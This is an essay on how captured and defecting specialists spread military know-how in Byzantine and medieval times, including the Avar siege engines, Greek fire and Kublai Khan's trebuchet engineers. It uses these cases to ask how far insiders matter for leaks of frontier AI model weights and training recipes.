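# Captured Specialists and the Spread of Military Know-How: From the Avar Siege Engines to Frontier AI

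## The question: what moves when a specialist changes sides

In the 580s the Avars, steppe nomads who were raiding the Byzantine Empire's Balkan provinces, captured a soldier named Bousas near the fort of Appiaria on the Danube. The Byzantine historian Theophylact Simocatta relates that the garrison refused to ransom Bousas, and that he saved his life by teaching his captors to build a siege engine. The fort soon fell, and the Avars used that engine as a model to take many other Byzantine cities. McCotter (2003), in *Byzantines, Avars and the Introduction of the Trebuchet*, suspects that the story may be fiction, but it reflects a real and old fear that a trained person who goes over to the enemy will bring a weapon with them.

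The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, have a similar worry about their insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to their secrets. What can the record of captured craftsmen and defecting scientists teach people who want to stop frontier AI from leaking through insiders? It may not teach them much. On the usual reading, Bousas mattered because the Avars had no other way to get what he knew. But a stolen AI model is a computer file, and the thief may not need a specialist to use it.

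### What there is to take

Suppose an army wants its neighbour's stone-thrower. It is the simplest kind, which historians call a traction trebuchet, and has a beam on a pivot with a sling at one end and ropes at the other. A crew works it by pulling on the ropes at the same time. Several different things could cross the border.

The *artefact* is the finished machine, which someone can carry off and use. A captured siege engine will throw stones until a part breaks, and a good carpenter may be able to copy it.

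A drawing of the engine, with measurements, is *explicit knowledge*, so it can be sent without anyone who understands the machine. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files.

The crew's skill is *tacit knowledge*, which MacKenzie and Spinardi describe as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Haulers learn to pull in unison by practising, preferably beside someone who has done it before. A *specialist* is a person whose trained skill lets others build or use a technology, and specialists usually have both tacit and explicit knowledge.

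Building and using a siege engine also takes timber, rope, stones and labourers. These are *complementary resources*, the things a recipient must already have before stolen knowledge is any use. The list is much longer for a nuclear weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the device.

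MacKenzie and Spinardi's bracket, "and perhaps cannot be", covers both knowledge that could be written down and knowledge that could not, which are easy to confuse. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives as an example of tacit knowledge the Iranian engineers who kept losing gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. But "wear fabric gloves" is an instruction that can be written down, and the Iranians just didn't have it. They worked it out by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. A hauler's timing is different because written instructions can't give someone else the skill. Epstein (2005), in *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-1800*,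 treats tacit and explicit knowledge as the two ends of a continuum. This seems right, and it means that the question of whether a piece of knowledge is tacit rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

The mixture also differs from one machine to the next. The Byzantines' own catapults were torsion artillery, powered by twisted bundles of sinew or hair. McCotter points out that their users had to maintain these springs, especially in damp weather, and train gunners. The basic traction trebuchet was all wood, with a single moving part. An enemy who learned of both machines on the same day would probably have had the trebuchet working long before the catapult. So it makes little sense to ask how much skill "weapons" or "AI" require in general.

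### Files, texts and skills in AI

A large AI model consists of an enormous set of numbers called *model weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as it works through the training data. The finished weights are the artefact, stored as a file, and they are enough to run the model with suitable hardware and software.

An *algorithmic insight* is closer to the drawing, because in most cases it is a text, sometimes a very short one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. One insight may be a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences, while another takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. An insight's value doesn't depend on its size. Participants in the RAND workshop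 thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A *training recipe* is the full set of choices developers make about data, code, settings and the order of steps to produce a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents, and as knowledge that its developers hold. A Bousas might still matter because of that last form. For instance, a developer remembers which promising ideas failed, and people seldom document their failures carefully. It is an empirical question how much of a recipe is unwritten, and whether a competent stranger could rebuild that part from the code and documents in a week or would need two years.

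These boundaries are not sharp, since someone who studies stolen weights can recover some of the techniques that went into them. But the two kinds of theft have different consequences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that whoever holds the weight file of a frontier model can run it and adapt it at once, with no research of their own. A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. Unlike the weights of a single model, the recipe can be used again for later models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rival who had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have used it to improve every later one it built.

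This account is a plausible judgement by informed people, but not a measurement. The study drew on twenty experts, most of them in security, and only one counted AI research among their fields. That is thin evidence for how much of a training recipe is held in people's skills and memory.

### Three claims

The argument from history makes two claims about the past. The doubt about whether it applies to AI is a claim about the present.

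1. Specialists who changed sides, willingly or not, made weapons spread faster than they would have spread anyway.
2. They had this effect because the skill was tacit, so that a captured machine or a written description would not have done instead.
3. An AI artefact demands no such skill from the person who takes it.

The claim about speed is hard to establish, since nobody can test how long the Avars would have taken in the 580s without Bousas. Some evidence from the nuclear age also weighs against it. Carrigan finds that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The mass flight of Soviet weapons scientists to rogue states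 that Western governments feared after 1991 never happened.

If anything, Carrigan's cases suggest that people are important carriers of know-how. But they undermine the picture of the foreign expert who crosses over and hands the enemy a weapon. If the usual carrier is a student who goes home, an organisation that watches only for defectors is watching the wrong people. Controls on staff achieve very little if weapons would have spread just as fast without specialists moving, and in that case the effort should go into controlling materials and machines.

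The claim about tacit skill has strong support for the period before 1800. Epstein holds that virtually all technical knowledge in premodern Europe "was, and had to be, transferred in the flesh". Guild statutes never laid down what an apprentice should learn, because nobody could specify it. The guilds judged training by its results, and from the late Middle Ages many candidates had to make a masterpiece. Epstein is writing about crafts in general, including cathedral building, and not about weapons in particular. A more basic problem is that if all knowledge travelled in the flesh, the premodern record contains hardly any cases of documents travelling alone to compare with the specialists. Such cases have to come from the twentieth century, when spies could steal blueprints in large numbers.

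Even there, well-informed people have misjudged how much the written part covers. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, saying that designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

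But a captured specialist may matter for reasons other than tacit skill. He may remember a set of measurements, know where the wall is weak, or bring the news that such a machine works. This is all explicit knowledge, which had few other ways to travel at the time but which a thief today can steal over a network. If specialists usually mattered for this reason, old weapons spread slowly because communications were slow, and nobody should count on a shortage of skill to slow the spread of anything today.

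Most of the comparison depends on whether AI artefacts need skilled people to use them, and the answer may well differ between model weights and model training. If weights can be used without skilled people, anyone who reasons from the historical record will underestimate how fast they could spread. Bousas could teach only so many Avars at a time, and Epstein estimates that top-level expertise takes about ten years of training, in crafts as in chess. Whoever holds a weight file can make as many exact copies as they like.

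The kind of person who poses a risk also changes. The Avars needed a captive who understood siege engines, whereas a rival who wants a model's weights needs someone with access to the file, who might be a systems administrator who has never trained a model. The rival would still need a large stock of specialised chips to run a frontier model at any scale, much as the Avars needed timber and men for their trebuchets.

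If running and adapting a frontier model instead takes skills that few people have, the claim fails for weights. Thieves would then need specialists after all, and the old pattern of slow spread from person to person would be a better guide than the sceptics allow. That pattern may hold for training know-how either way. If training depends partly on skill, a rival who steals the code but hires nobody should expect to lose time, as the Iranian engineers did, and to ruin expensive runs because it lacks knowledge that a former employee could have explained in a minute.

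### Ways of leaving

"Changing sides" covers acts that a court, or any decent person, would treat very differently.

*Capture* means that the other side seizes the specialist and forces them to share what they know. Its nearest equivalent in a modern company is extortion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common method, in which the adversary persuades someone to do a small favour, reveals that it was a serious offence, and threatens to expose them unless they keep helping. *Defection* means that the specialist chooses to join a rival, whether for money, out of conviction or because of a grudge. Bousas is hard to classify. Theophylact describes him as a prisoner under threat of death, but also as a man taking revenge on the comrades who abandoned him, and McCotter calls him a deserter.

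*Ordinary job change* differs from both. People who change employers are generally free to take their competence with them, but not their employer's files or trade secrets. Tacit knowledge makes that line hard to draw, because people can't hand back a skill when they leave. The RAND study notes that former employees may not even realise that something they know is proprietary.

*Careless talk* occurs when a researcher who has no intention of leaving or betraying anyone explains a little too much, for example over dinner at a conference, perhaps to a stranger who has deliberately steered the conversation there. The RAND participants repeatedly ranked human channels like this among their greatest concerns, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some insights.

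*Whistleblowing* is disclosure meant to expose danger or wrongdoing, typically to a regulator, a journalist or the public. It may reveal secrets, but its purpose is not to arm a rival, and many countries protect some forms of it by law. A company that treats every disclosure as theft will also silence the people best placed to warn that its systems are unsafe.

RAND treats most of these together for a practical reason. It is concerned with the loss of confidentiality, and a secret is equally lost whether an employee sold it or let it slip. That grouping works for choosing security measures but doesn't settle who is to blame. The word "insider" causes similar trouble. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reserves it for a person who betrays trust. The broader sense, anyone with authorised access, usefully includes loyal people who talk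 too much.

### What an analogy can bear

A similarity between a Danube fort and an AI laboratory can suggest a mechanism to look for, such as a recipient who has the materials and lacks only the skill, but it proves nothing about the laboratory. A single well-attested case can refute the claim that such a thing never happens. Historical cases can't show how often it happens, because chroniclers wrote about the cities that fell and had little reason to mention captives who taught their captors nothing useful or whose engines collapsed at the first shot. Patterns of imitation also change with the technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) compare the Anglo-German naval rivalry of 1890 to 1915 with China's attempts to copy American stealth fighters. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made the best of them harder to imitate, by enough to offset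 the effects of globalisation and easier communication. A frontier model is also enormously complex, but copying its weights requires no understanding of it, so it is unclear whether their finding should raise or lower an estimate for AI.

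## The Avar episode: what two Byzantine texts say

Most of what historians know about how the Avars acquired siege engines comes from two authors, neither of them a soldier. Theophylact Simocatta was a lawyer, born in Egypt probably towards the end of the 580s, so he was at most a small child when the Avars captured Bousas. He wrote his history of the emperor Maurice's reign some forty years later. John, archbishop of the rich Aegean port of Thessalonica, described an Avar siege of the city in what seem to be sermons on the miracles of its patron, Saint Demetrius. Theophylact explains how the Avars learned to build an engine, and John describes the engines they used. If the two accounts fit together, the fifty engines outside Thessalonica came from what Bousas taught his captors. But historians disagree about whether his capture came before the siege, and about whether he taught the Avars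 to build that kind of engine.

### The captive of Appiaria

The story fills about a page of Whitby and Whitby's (1986) English translation, *The History of Theophylact Simocatta*. Bousas was a soldier in the fort at Appiaria, known for being first into any danger. One day he rode out to hunt, strayed too far, and the Avars caught him. They threatened to spear him, but he persuaded them that a ransom would be more useful to them than his death. They led him up to the fort and announced that they would kill him in front of the garrison unless it paid. Bousas wept, listed his battles and showed his scars. The people inside still refused because, according to Theophylact, they had listened to a man who was rumoured to be sleeping with Bousas's wife.

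Bousas then offered his captors the fort itself in return for his life, and they swore not to kill him if he kept his word. He taught them to build a siege machine, which they had not known how to do, and prepared it himself for what Whitby and Whitby translate as "a long-range assault". Appiaria fell shortly afterwards, in 586 or 587.

Theophylact seems to have taken this story from a different source than the rest of the campaign. Whitby and Whitby point out that he announces it as a digression, and that to fit it in he has to jump from the Thracian plain across the Haemus mountains to the Danube and back. The story also fits poorly with what follows. The Avars went on to attack Beroe, Diocletianopolis, Philippopolis and Adrianople, and failed to take any of them. The people of Beroe fought hard and then bought them off with a small sum, while at Diocletianopolis the catapults on the walls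 kept them from getting close. An army that had just learned how to take cities should have done better. But Theophylact doesn't say how soon the easy victories followed, and Vryonis (2003), in *Byzantium, its Slavic Elements and their Culture*, finds some forty walled forts in Theophylact's history that the Avars and their Slav subjects took with siege machines.

The story is also suspiciously neat. Theophylact has Bousas reason that people who forget a favour deserve to suffer first, and the fort then falls to the man its people abandoned. It works as a lesson about looking after people, whether or not it happened. *The nomadic art of war* (Kardaras, 2015) reports that historians Walter Pohl and Florin Curta have both suggested that the story may follow a literary commonplace, in which barbarians can master siegecraft only if a Roman betrays it to them. McCotter observes that Byzantine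 literature has many deserters who help an enemy into a town, though he allows that this story may be based on a real captured engineer.

Bousas may not have been a specialist. Theophylact describes a brave soldier who liked hunting, and never mentions any training in machines. Theophanes, a chronicler of the early ninth century, is the first to call him an engineer, and also describes the device as a battering ram. Vryonis nevertheless writes that the Avars captured the town's military engineer. The difference matters for any security lesson drawn from the story. If an ordinary soldier could pick up the design by serving near such machines, then thousands of men in the empire's forts could have taught it to the Avars, and guarding the engineers would not have kept it secret.

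### More than fifty stone-throwers

The siege Archbishop John describes lasted a week. According to the English version in *All the Slavs of the Miracles of Saint Demetrius*, the attackers arrived at night, mistook a fortified shrine outside the walls for the city, and spent hours around it. They tried ladders and failed, then spent two days gathering food and building machines. They brought a battering ram up to one of the gates, but burned it themselves after the defenders hung out a grappling iron that John calls as harmless as a child's toy. Men under hide-covered sheds hacked at the outer wall until a party of citizens came out and drove them off.

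The attackers next brought up the stone-throwers, more than fifty of them against the eastern wall by Kardaras's reading. In Vryonis's translation, each had a four-sided frame, broad at the base and narrower at the top. A thick cylinder with iron-clad ends, evidently the axle, lay across the top, and the builders had nailed timbers as big as the beams of a large house to it. Slings hung at the back and strong ropes at the front. Boards covered three sides of the frame to keep off arrows. When the defenders set one machine alight, the attackers withdrew the machines, then brought them back the next day with fresh hides over the boards and placed them closer to the wall.

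This is recognisably a traction trebuchet. It shot fast, judging by John's remark on how frequent the stones were, but inaccurately. McCotter notes that some stones fell short and others flew too far, and that John contrasts them with the accurate shooting of the city's own engines. Only one stone hit the wall, according to *All the Slavs of the Miracles of Saint Demetrius*.

Vryonis treats this as an eyewitness account, and John does describe himself as up on the walls. But he was preaching about a miracle, so he needed a terrifying enemy that failed for no earthly reason. He calls the stones mountains, says that neither earth nor buildings could bear them, and then has them miss. His description of how the machines were built is more believable than his account of their aim, because details such as the iron on an axle served no religious purpose. Even so, McCotter passes on a warning from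 Michael Whitby that John may be describing machines of his own later day and assuming that the besiegers had the same ones.

The end of the siege had little to do with artillery. The Avars hadn't brought enough food. The grain they looted from the countryside lasted one night, and after that they ate fruit, then roots and grass. On the seventh day they panicked and fled to the hills, and by the next morning they had gone. Deserters told the citizens that their commander had promised them a city emptied by plague, which they would take in a day.

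### Tower, ram or trebuchet

Theophylact calls what Bousas prepared a *helepolis* ("city-taker"), a word Greek writers used for several different siege engines. In 307 BC it meant a huge moving tower, and in the first century AD Josephus used it for a battering ram. The Byzantinist George Dennis suggests in *Byzantine Heavy Artillery* (1998) that people gave the name to whatever they considered the most powerful siege weapon of their time.

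The verb beside it is *akrobolizein*. According to McCotter, if the verb means to shoot from on high, Bousas built a tower that overlooked the walls, and if it means to shoot from afar, he built stone-throwing artillery. Most translators have chosen artillery.

Dennis goes further and argues that it was a trebuchet, a reading he credits to Chevedden's *The Invention of the Counterweight Trebuchet* (2000), then unpublished. His main evidence is later usage. Byzantine authors had another word for a siege tower and almost always used *helepolis* for a stone-throwing machine, in several cases one so large that it can only have been a trebuchet. He also draws on the *Strategikon*, a military manual of Maurice's time. Its instructions for the infantry include bringing wagons with *ballistae*, the old word for catapults, "revolving at both ends". Dennis had once translated this as a wagon with a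 swivelling catapult at each end. He now takes it to mean a beam that swings up and down like a seesaw, which torsion engines do not have.

If Dennis is right, the Byzantines already had trebuchets, and Bousas taught the Avars about a weapon his own side used. But the manual probably dates from between 592 and 602, several years after Appiaria, so it can't show that Byzantine soldiers had the machine before Bousas's capture. For that, Dennis has to rely on the Bousas story itself. The word *helepolis* also had no settled meaning when Theophylact wrote. Kardaras thinks the poet George of Pisidia meant towers by the *helepoleis* he mentions at the siege of Constantinople in 626.

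McCotter assumes instead that a Byzantine soldier would have taught standard Byzantine artillery, which was powered by torsion. The machines outside Thessalonica had ropes and a swinging beam, so if Bousas taught torsion, those machines did not come from his teaching, which makes it harder to connect the two texts.

Another passage in Theophylact shows how little the sources can settle. In the same year, 587, a Byzantine army bombarded a Persian fort, and many of the stones flew over it. Dennis thinks the gunners meant to drop some stones inside the fort, and that the men who worked in shifts were teams of rope-pullers. McCotter wonders whether the gunners were novices with a new weapon, perhaps one they had copied from the Avars. In Whitby and Whitby's translation, the men only relieve one another in their "labours", which could describe the crew of any engine.

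### 586 or 597

Archbishop John says that the attackers arrived on Sunday 22 September, while Maurice was emperor. During Maurice's reign (582–602), 22 September fell on a Sunday only in 586 and 597, so historians have to choose between those two years.

If the siege was in 586, the Avars brought more than fifty stone-throwers to Thessalonica before the lesson at Appiaria, or at most a few months after it. In that case, Theophylact was wrong to say that they knew nothing of such machines. If the siege was in 597, they had ten years to copy the engine and build more, and his account could be true. Paul Lemerle, who edited the *Miracles*, argued for 586, and McCotter and Kardaras agree with him. *The Evolution of Slavic Society and the Slavic Invasions in Greece* (Vryonis 1981) and *Some remarks on the first two major attempts of the Avaroslavs* (Korres 1998) put the siege in 597.

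The later date doesn't independently support the Bousas story, because Vryonis partly derived the date from it. As Kardaras reports the argument, the Avars learned to use siege engines in 587 and had them at Thessalonica, so the siege can't have happened in 586. This inference is reasonable for someone who already trusts Theophylact, but it gives a doubter no reason to believe him.

Vryonis also argues that the Avars and Slavs must have acquired siege engines between the earliest descriptions of their warfare and the siege of Thessalonica, and that Bousas explains how. The early descriptions, in Procopius, Theophylact and the *Strategikon*, mention nothing better than ladders for attacking a wall, whereas at Thessalonica they had rams, sheds and catapults. But if the *Strategikon* dates from the 590s, its author was writing after the Avars had, on Vryonis's own chronology, already learned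 from Bousas. If he could leave out engines they had by then, the omission is poor evidence that they lacked them earlier.

Kardaras argued against Vryonis in *The episode of Bousas (586/7) and the use of siege engines* (2005) and repeats the case in his 2015 study. By his dating, the Avars took eight Balkan towns in the autumn of 585, almost all of them walled by Justinian. Theophylact writes that this cost them "sweat and trouble", which Kardaras takes to imply assaults with engines. He also cites three strong fortresses that fell in 584. The argument has some force, but he overstates it. One of the three is Singidunum, modern Belgrade, and elsewhere in the same study he lists its capture as a surprise attack. Armies without engines can take walled towns by surprise, hunger or bargaining. The Avars had captured Sirmium in 581 or 582 only after a three-year siege, which doesn't suggest that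 they were good at breaching walls.

The date of the siege remains open, but whichever date is right, Theophylact's claim that the Avars were completely ignorant of siege engines looks doubtful, because they had other people to learn from.

### Other possible teachers

By the 580s the Avars ruled over several peoples who had attacked fortified cities before, and Kardaras collects the cases. The Huns used wheeled platforms, rams and ladders against Naissus in 442. The Kutrigurs, nomads from the steppes north of the Black Sea, used ladders and siege engines against a Byzantine fort in Thrace in 558 or 559, and became Avar subjects within about ten years. In 551 the Sabirs, a Hunnic people allied with the Byzantines, built three hide-covered rams at the siege of Petra by a method that neither the Byzantines nor their Persian enemies knew. McCotter notes that both empires quickly adopted the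 Sabir ram. So the Byzantines sometimes learned siegecraft from the nomads, the reverse of what Theophylact describes in the story of Bousas.

Kardaras concludes that the Avars more plausibly learned from these subjects than from a prisoner at Appiaria, though he admits that no source describes the Avars using engines before then. He reports that Vryonis knew of the Kutrigurs but dismissed them as "temporary interlopers" who passed nothing on. The nomad cases also mostly involve rams and ladders, and someone who can hang a ram from a frame can't necessarily build a trebuchet. Kardaras leaves open whether the nomads built their machines themselves or had captives and deserters do it. If they used captives, the Avars' knowledge may still have come from an unnamed captive like Bousas, two or three generations earlier.

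The trebuchet may have come by a longer route, from China. Chevedden, Eigenbrod and colleagues (1995) date its invention there to between the fifth and third centuries BC, and its arrival in the Mediterranean to the sixth century AD. The Avars reached Europe from Central Asia in the 550s, at about the right time, and McCotter thinks them the likeliest carriers, though no author describes them carrying it. McCotter also suggests how both Byzantine texts could be largely true. The Avars may already have had their own trebuchets at Thessalonica in 586, and a year later wanted Bousas's torsion engine for its better range and accuracy. Theophylact would then have been wrong only in thinking that they had never seen a siege engine before.

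### What the machine asked of its crew

Torsion engines need more upkeep than traction trebuchets but are easier to shoot consistently. A torsion engine stores its energy before the shot, so the gunner can wind a well-kept machine to the same point each time and expect the same result. A traction trebuchet gets its energy from a crowd of people pulling during the shot, and their pull varies slightly each time.

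For a stone of a given weight released at a given angle, the range is roughly proportional to the energy the machine gives it. If the crew pulls one-tenth less hard than last time, a stone that would have travelled a hundred metres lands about ten metres short. This is enough to miss a city wall, and Archbishop John describes such misses, with some stones falling short and others going long. Skilled crews could presumably narrow the spread by practising. Leo the Deacon, a tenth-century historian whom Dennis cites, wrote that these engines were useless with an inexperienced crew.

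So the design and the skill may have travelled separately. If the siege of Thessalonica took place in 597, the Avars' followers had been able to build trebuchets for a decade but still couldn't hit the city wall with them. That would fit the idea that a captive can hand over a design in days, while a crew needs far longer to learn good timing. But the crews may have aimed badly for other reasons. Men hauling the ropes behind boards on three sides could hardly have seen where their stones landed. Many of them may have been Slavs on their first siege, with no connection to whoever had trained at Appiaria. Modern reconstructions could show how quickly an inexperienced crew improves, but according to *Traction Trebuchet*, an article on experimental archaeology, people who build these machines have published very little about the work.

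There is a little evidence of skill among the defenders. Dennis mentions sailors from supply ships who helped to defend Thessalonica and were experienced operators of stone-throwers. He places them next to Archbishop John's description, as if they belonged to the same siege, but the page he cites falls within the pages that Kardaras gives for a later siege, in 617 or 618. The sailors therefore can't explain why the defenders shot better in the first siege. They do show that, a generation later, experienced crews were notable enough to mention and routinely moved about the empire.

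By then the Avars had become dangerous besiegers. Thessalonica held out against them in 617 or 618. Refugees in the city had come from Naissus and Serdica, which the Avars had taken a few years before, and knew what the engines could do. In 626 the Avars attacked Constantinople with stone-throwers, hide-covered sheds and up to twelve wooden towers as high as the ramparts. Kardaras considers these machines equal to the Byzantines' own. The attack also failed, partly at sea.

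For boats, the Avars relied on Slavs, who built dugouts from single tree trunks that were good for crossing rivers. When Slavs attacked Thessalonica by water around 614, Vryonis relates, their boats ran into one another, and a drowning man could overturn a dugout by grabbing its side. Twelve years later, Byzantine warships destroyed the Slav boats at Constantinople. The Slavs settled near Thessalonica did not have vessels fit for the open sea until the 670s, and Vryonis believes they learned about the sea from their Byzantine neighbours. If he and Theophylact are both right, a prisoner could teach his captors to build a stone-thrower during one siege, but the Slavs took about sixty years to learn seafaring from the people they lived beside.

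The trebuchet may also have spread without a teacher. McCotter thinks the Byzantines copied it from the Avars, although it was less accurate than the weapon they already had, because it could throw heavier stones and was easy to make larger. Big torsion engines were rare and hard to move. He judges it possible that the Byzantines built their own trebuchets within a year of first facing them. They would have needed only to watch the machine being used against them. This is conjecture on his part, but it's plausible for a wooden machine whose working parts are all in view.

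### Masons on loan

John of Ephesus, a church historian, is a better-placed witness, since he was still writing in 584, within a few years of the events. He reports a different transfer of skill to the Avars. He says that the Avars, while professing friendship, asked the emperor Justin II for craftsmen and masons to build their ruler a palace and a bath, and Justin sent them. When the men had finished and asked to go home, the ruler seized them and demanded a bridge over the Danube. They answered that nobody could bridge a river as wide as a sea, and that the emperor would put them to death for doing it. The ruler had two of them beheaded. The rest asked for the largest trees the Avars could find and built a very strong bridge.

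Justin's successor Tiberius tried to cut the bridge and couldn't, and the Avars went on to demand the nearby city of Sirmium. John of Ephesus disliked the Avars and fills the passage with their treachery, so the dialogue may well be invented. The outline of his account is more credible than Theophylact's, since John wrote soon after the events and his story doesn't depend on an adulterer or a wronged hero.

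These masons' own emperor had lent them to the Avars as a favour, so they were neither defectors nor prisoners of war. They became dangerous when the Avars forced them to build a bridge, which he had never agreed to. This didn't necessarily teach the Avars anything, since the masons did the skilled work. John of Ephesus then mentions that the Avars put up another bridge, without saying who built it. They may have used the captive masons again, or they may have learned the craft by watching a single bridge go up. Theophylact's account of Appiaria leaves the same uncertainty, because Bousas both taught the Avars and got the engine ready himself.

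### With Bousas and without him

If Theophylact was right, the Avars had timber, rope and plenty of labourers and lacked only the design, which Bousas supplied under threat of death. On his account, a fort that might have held out for years fell soon afterwards. The episode would then be a good example of a captive speeding up the spread of a weapon. It would be weak evidence for the importance of tacit skill, because the machine was simple enough for a soldier to explain in the middle of a siege, and Theophylact says that the Avars copied it afterwards without suggesting that they still needed Bousas. In AI terms, Bousas is more like someone who gives away an algorithmic insight in conversation than a veteran engineer whom a rival has to hire and keep.

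If instead somebody made him up, his story isn't evidence of how the Avars learned siegecraft, but it does show how the Byzantines explained it to themselves. They found it easier to believe in a traitor than in nomads who had brought siegecraft with them or learned it from their subjects. A general who believed the story would have watched his own engineers closely, and it would have made no difference. A company that sees a rival using its methods can make the same mistake and hunt for a leaker when the rival has worked the methods out from what it could already see.

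Even if Bousas was invented, people could still have been important carriers of know-how. On Kardaras's account, the carriers were Kutrigurs and other subject peoples, who brought what they knew with them when they came under Avar rule. They didn't have to betray anyone, and neither did the scientists in Carrigan's nuclear cases who trained abroad and went home.

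## Other captured and defecting specialists before 1600

The Bousas story comes from one historian, who wrote decades later, and nobody can date the siege for certain. Several other cases before 1600 have better evidence. In some of them, a finished weapon changed hands without anyone who understood it, which gives some indication of how useful a machine was without its specialist.

### An engineer and thirty-six siphons

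In the autumn of 812 the Bulgars, under their ruler Krum, attacked Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea, with the help of an engineer who had deserted from the Byzantines. When the city fell, they captured Greek fire, the Byzantines' most secret weapon.

The Byzantine emperor Nikephoros I stationed a baptised Arab engineer at Adrianople, cut his pay and, when he complained, had him beaten. The engineer went over to the Bulgars and taught them everything he knew about siege engines. Their ruler, Krum, besieged Mesembria in mid-October 812, and by 5 November people in Constantinople knew that it had fallen. No chronicler names the engineer. The Prosopography of the Byzantine Empire lists him as *Anonymus 22*, in an entry based mainly on Theophanes.

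Three weeks was a short time in which to take a walled port, but the engineer may have spent far longer teaching the Bulgars. He deserted during Nikephoros's reign, which ran from 802 to 811, so they had him for at least a year and perhaps as many as ten. His grievance should be treated with some caution. Marsh, in *Nicephorus I A. D. 802-811*, describes Theophanes as a hostile and often unfair witness who objected to the emperor's church and financial policies. Theophanes therefore had a motive to portray the emperor as so mean that he drove his own engineer to the enemy. His account of the siege engines is more credible, because he was writing within a few years of the siege and many of his readers would have remembered it.

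The secret weapon was Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine warships squirted at enemy ships. According to Kokoszko and Leszka's *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, the crew probably heated oil in a sealed container over a small brazier, raised the pressure with a pump called a siphon, and released the oil through a swivelling nozzle, lighting it at the mouth with something like a lamp. The flame reached about fifteen metres. Theophanes reports that the Bulgars captured 36 brass siphons and a large stock of the liquid.

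The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has argued that the Bulgars learned the secret of Greek fire when they captured some of it, but Kokoszko and Leszka disagree. The Bulgars may first have used it between 174 and 203 years after the capture, at the fortress of Moria, and even there the defenders may only have carried torches, resin and some other fire-throwing device. Someone who examined the captured liquid might have recognised its main ingredients but not their proportions, and operators also had to know how hot to make the oil and when to open the valve.

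The siphons belonged on ships, and the Bulgars had no navy. A heavy apparatus with a range of fifteen metres was not much use to an army on land, however well its owners understood it. This is a simpler explanation than that the siphons were useless without a specialist. Kokoszko and Leszka also point to the trouble modern scholars have had reconstructing the device, but those scholars have only a few descriptions, while Krum had thirty-six originals and quite possibly some of the men who had operated them.

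### The refugee who brought Greek fire

The Byzantines themselves owed Greek fire to a man from enemy territory. Theophanes writes that Callinicus, an architect from Heliopolis in Syria, fled to them in the early 670s and made a "naval fire" that burned the Arabs' ships and crews. Kokoszko and Leszka note that Theophanes, who was writing some 140 years later, leaves it unclear whether Callinicus supplied the mixture, the means of squirting it, or both. The Byzantines already had a war fleet, access to crude oil that seeped to the surface near the Black Sea, and a long tradition of using fire in war, going back to Greek soldiers who used sulphur and pitch in the fifth century BC.

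Enemies and allies saw Greek fire many times but learned little by watching. The Bulgars were fighting on the Byzantine side in 717 and 718 when it burned Arab ships outside Constantinople. By 1002 or 1003 the defenders of Vidin, a Bulgarian fortress on the Danube, knew how to put the fire out, but Kokoszko and Leszka see no evidence that they could make it. Observers could see how a trebuchet worked, but Greek fire depended on a recipe and on the inside of a hot, closed vessel, which they could not see.

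The Arabs may have got further. Kokoszko and Leszka mention an allegation that Euphemios, a Byzantine commander in Sicily, gave the Arabs the secret, apparently in the 830s. They doubt that any rival mastered the weapon, but they quote a ninth-century Latin manuscript that describes Saracens going into battle with a furnace at the front of the ship, a copper vessel of flammable materials on top of it, and a bronze tube for spraying the enemy. If that description is accurate, the Arabs had something very similar. If they got it from Euphemios, an insider gave the secret away after about 160 years.

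The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire so closely that it was eventually lost. A 2026 Southern Cross University article on attempts to recreate the weapon dates the loss to the fall of the empire in 1453. Kokoszko and Leszka think the Byzantines may have forgotten the recipe by the early thirteenth century, when they were also losing access to the ingredients.

### Engineers on loan to Kublai Khan

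The Mongol ruler Kublai Khan laid siege to Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin cities on opposite banks of the Han River, in late 1268. The cities guarded the way into southern China, which the Song dynasty still held. According to the Chinese historians cited in Henry Yule's notes to *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, the cities were still holding out in 1271, when a Uighur general named Alihaiya urged Kublai to send west for engineers who could build and work machines that threw 150-pound stones. Kublai asked his nephew Abaka, who ruled Persia, and Abaka sent two men, Ala'uddin and his pupil Ismael.

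They demonstrated an engine before Kublai at his capital, received military rank, and set up their machines outside Xiangyang late in 1272. The noise and damage terrified the garrison. The Mongols stormed Fancheng first, and Xiangyang surrendered some weeks later, in March 1273.

Historians generally identify these machines as counterweight trebuchets, in which a heavy falling weight replaces the crew hauling on ropes. The weight pulls equally hard at every shot, so the crew no longer had to pull in unison, which the rope-pullers outside Thessalonica seem to have failed to do. But the machine was harder to build, because the frame had to carry the load. Some of the skill therefore moved from the many people who worked the machine to the few who built it, which would have made it worthwhile to send for two engineers.

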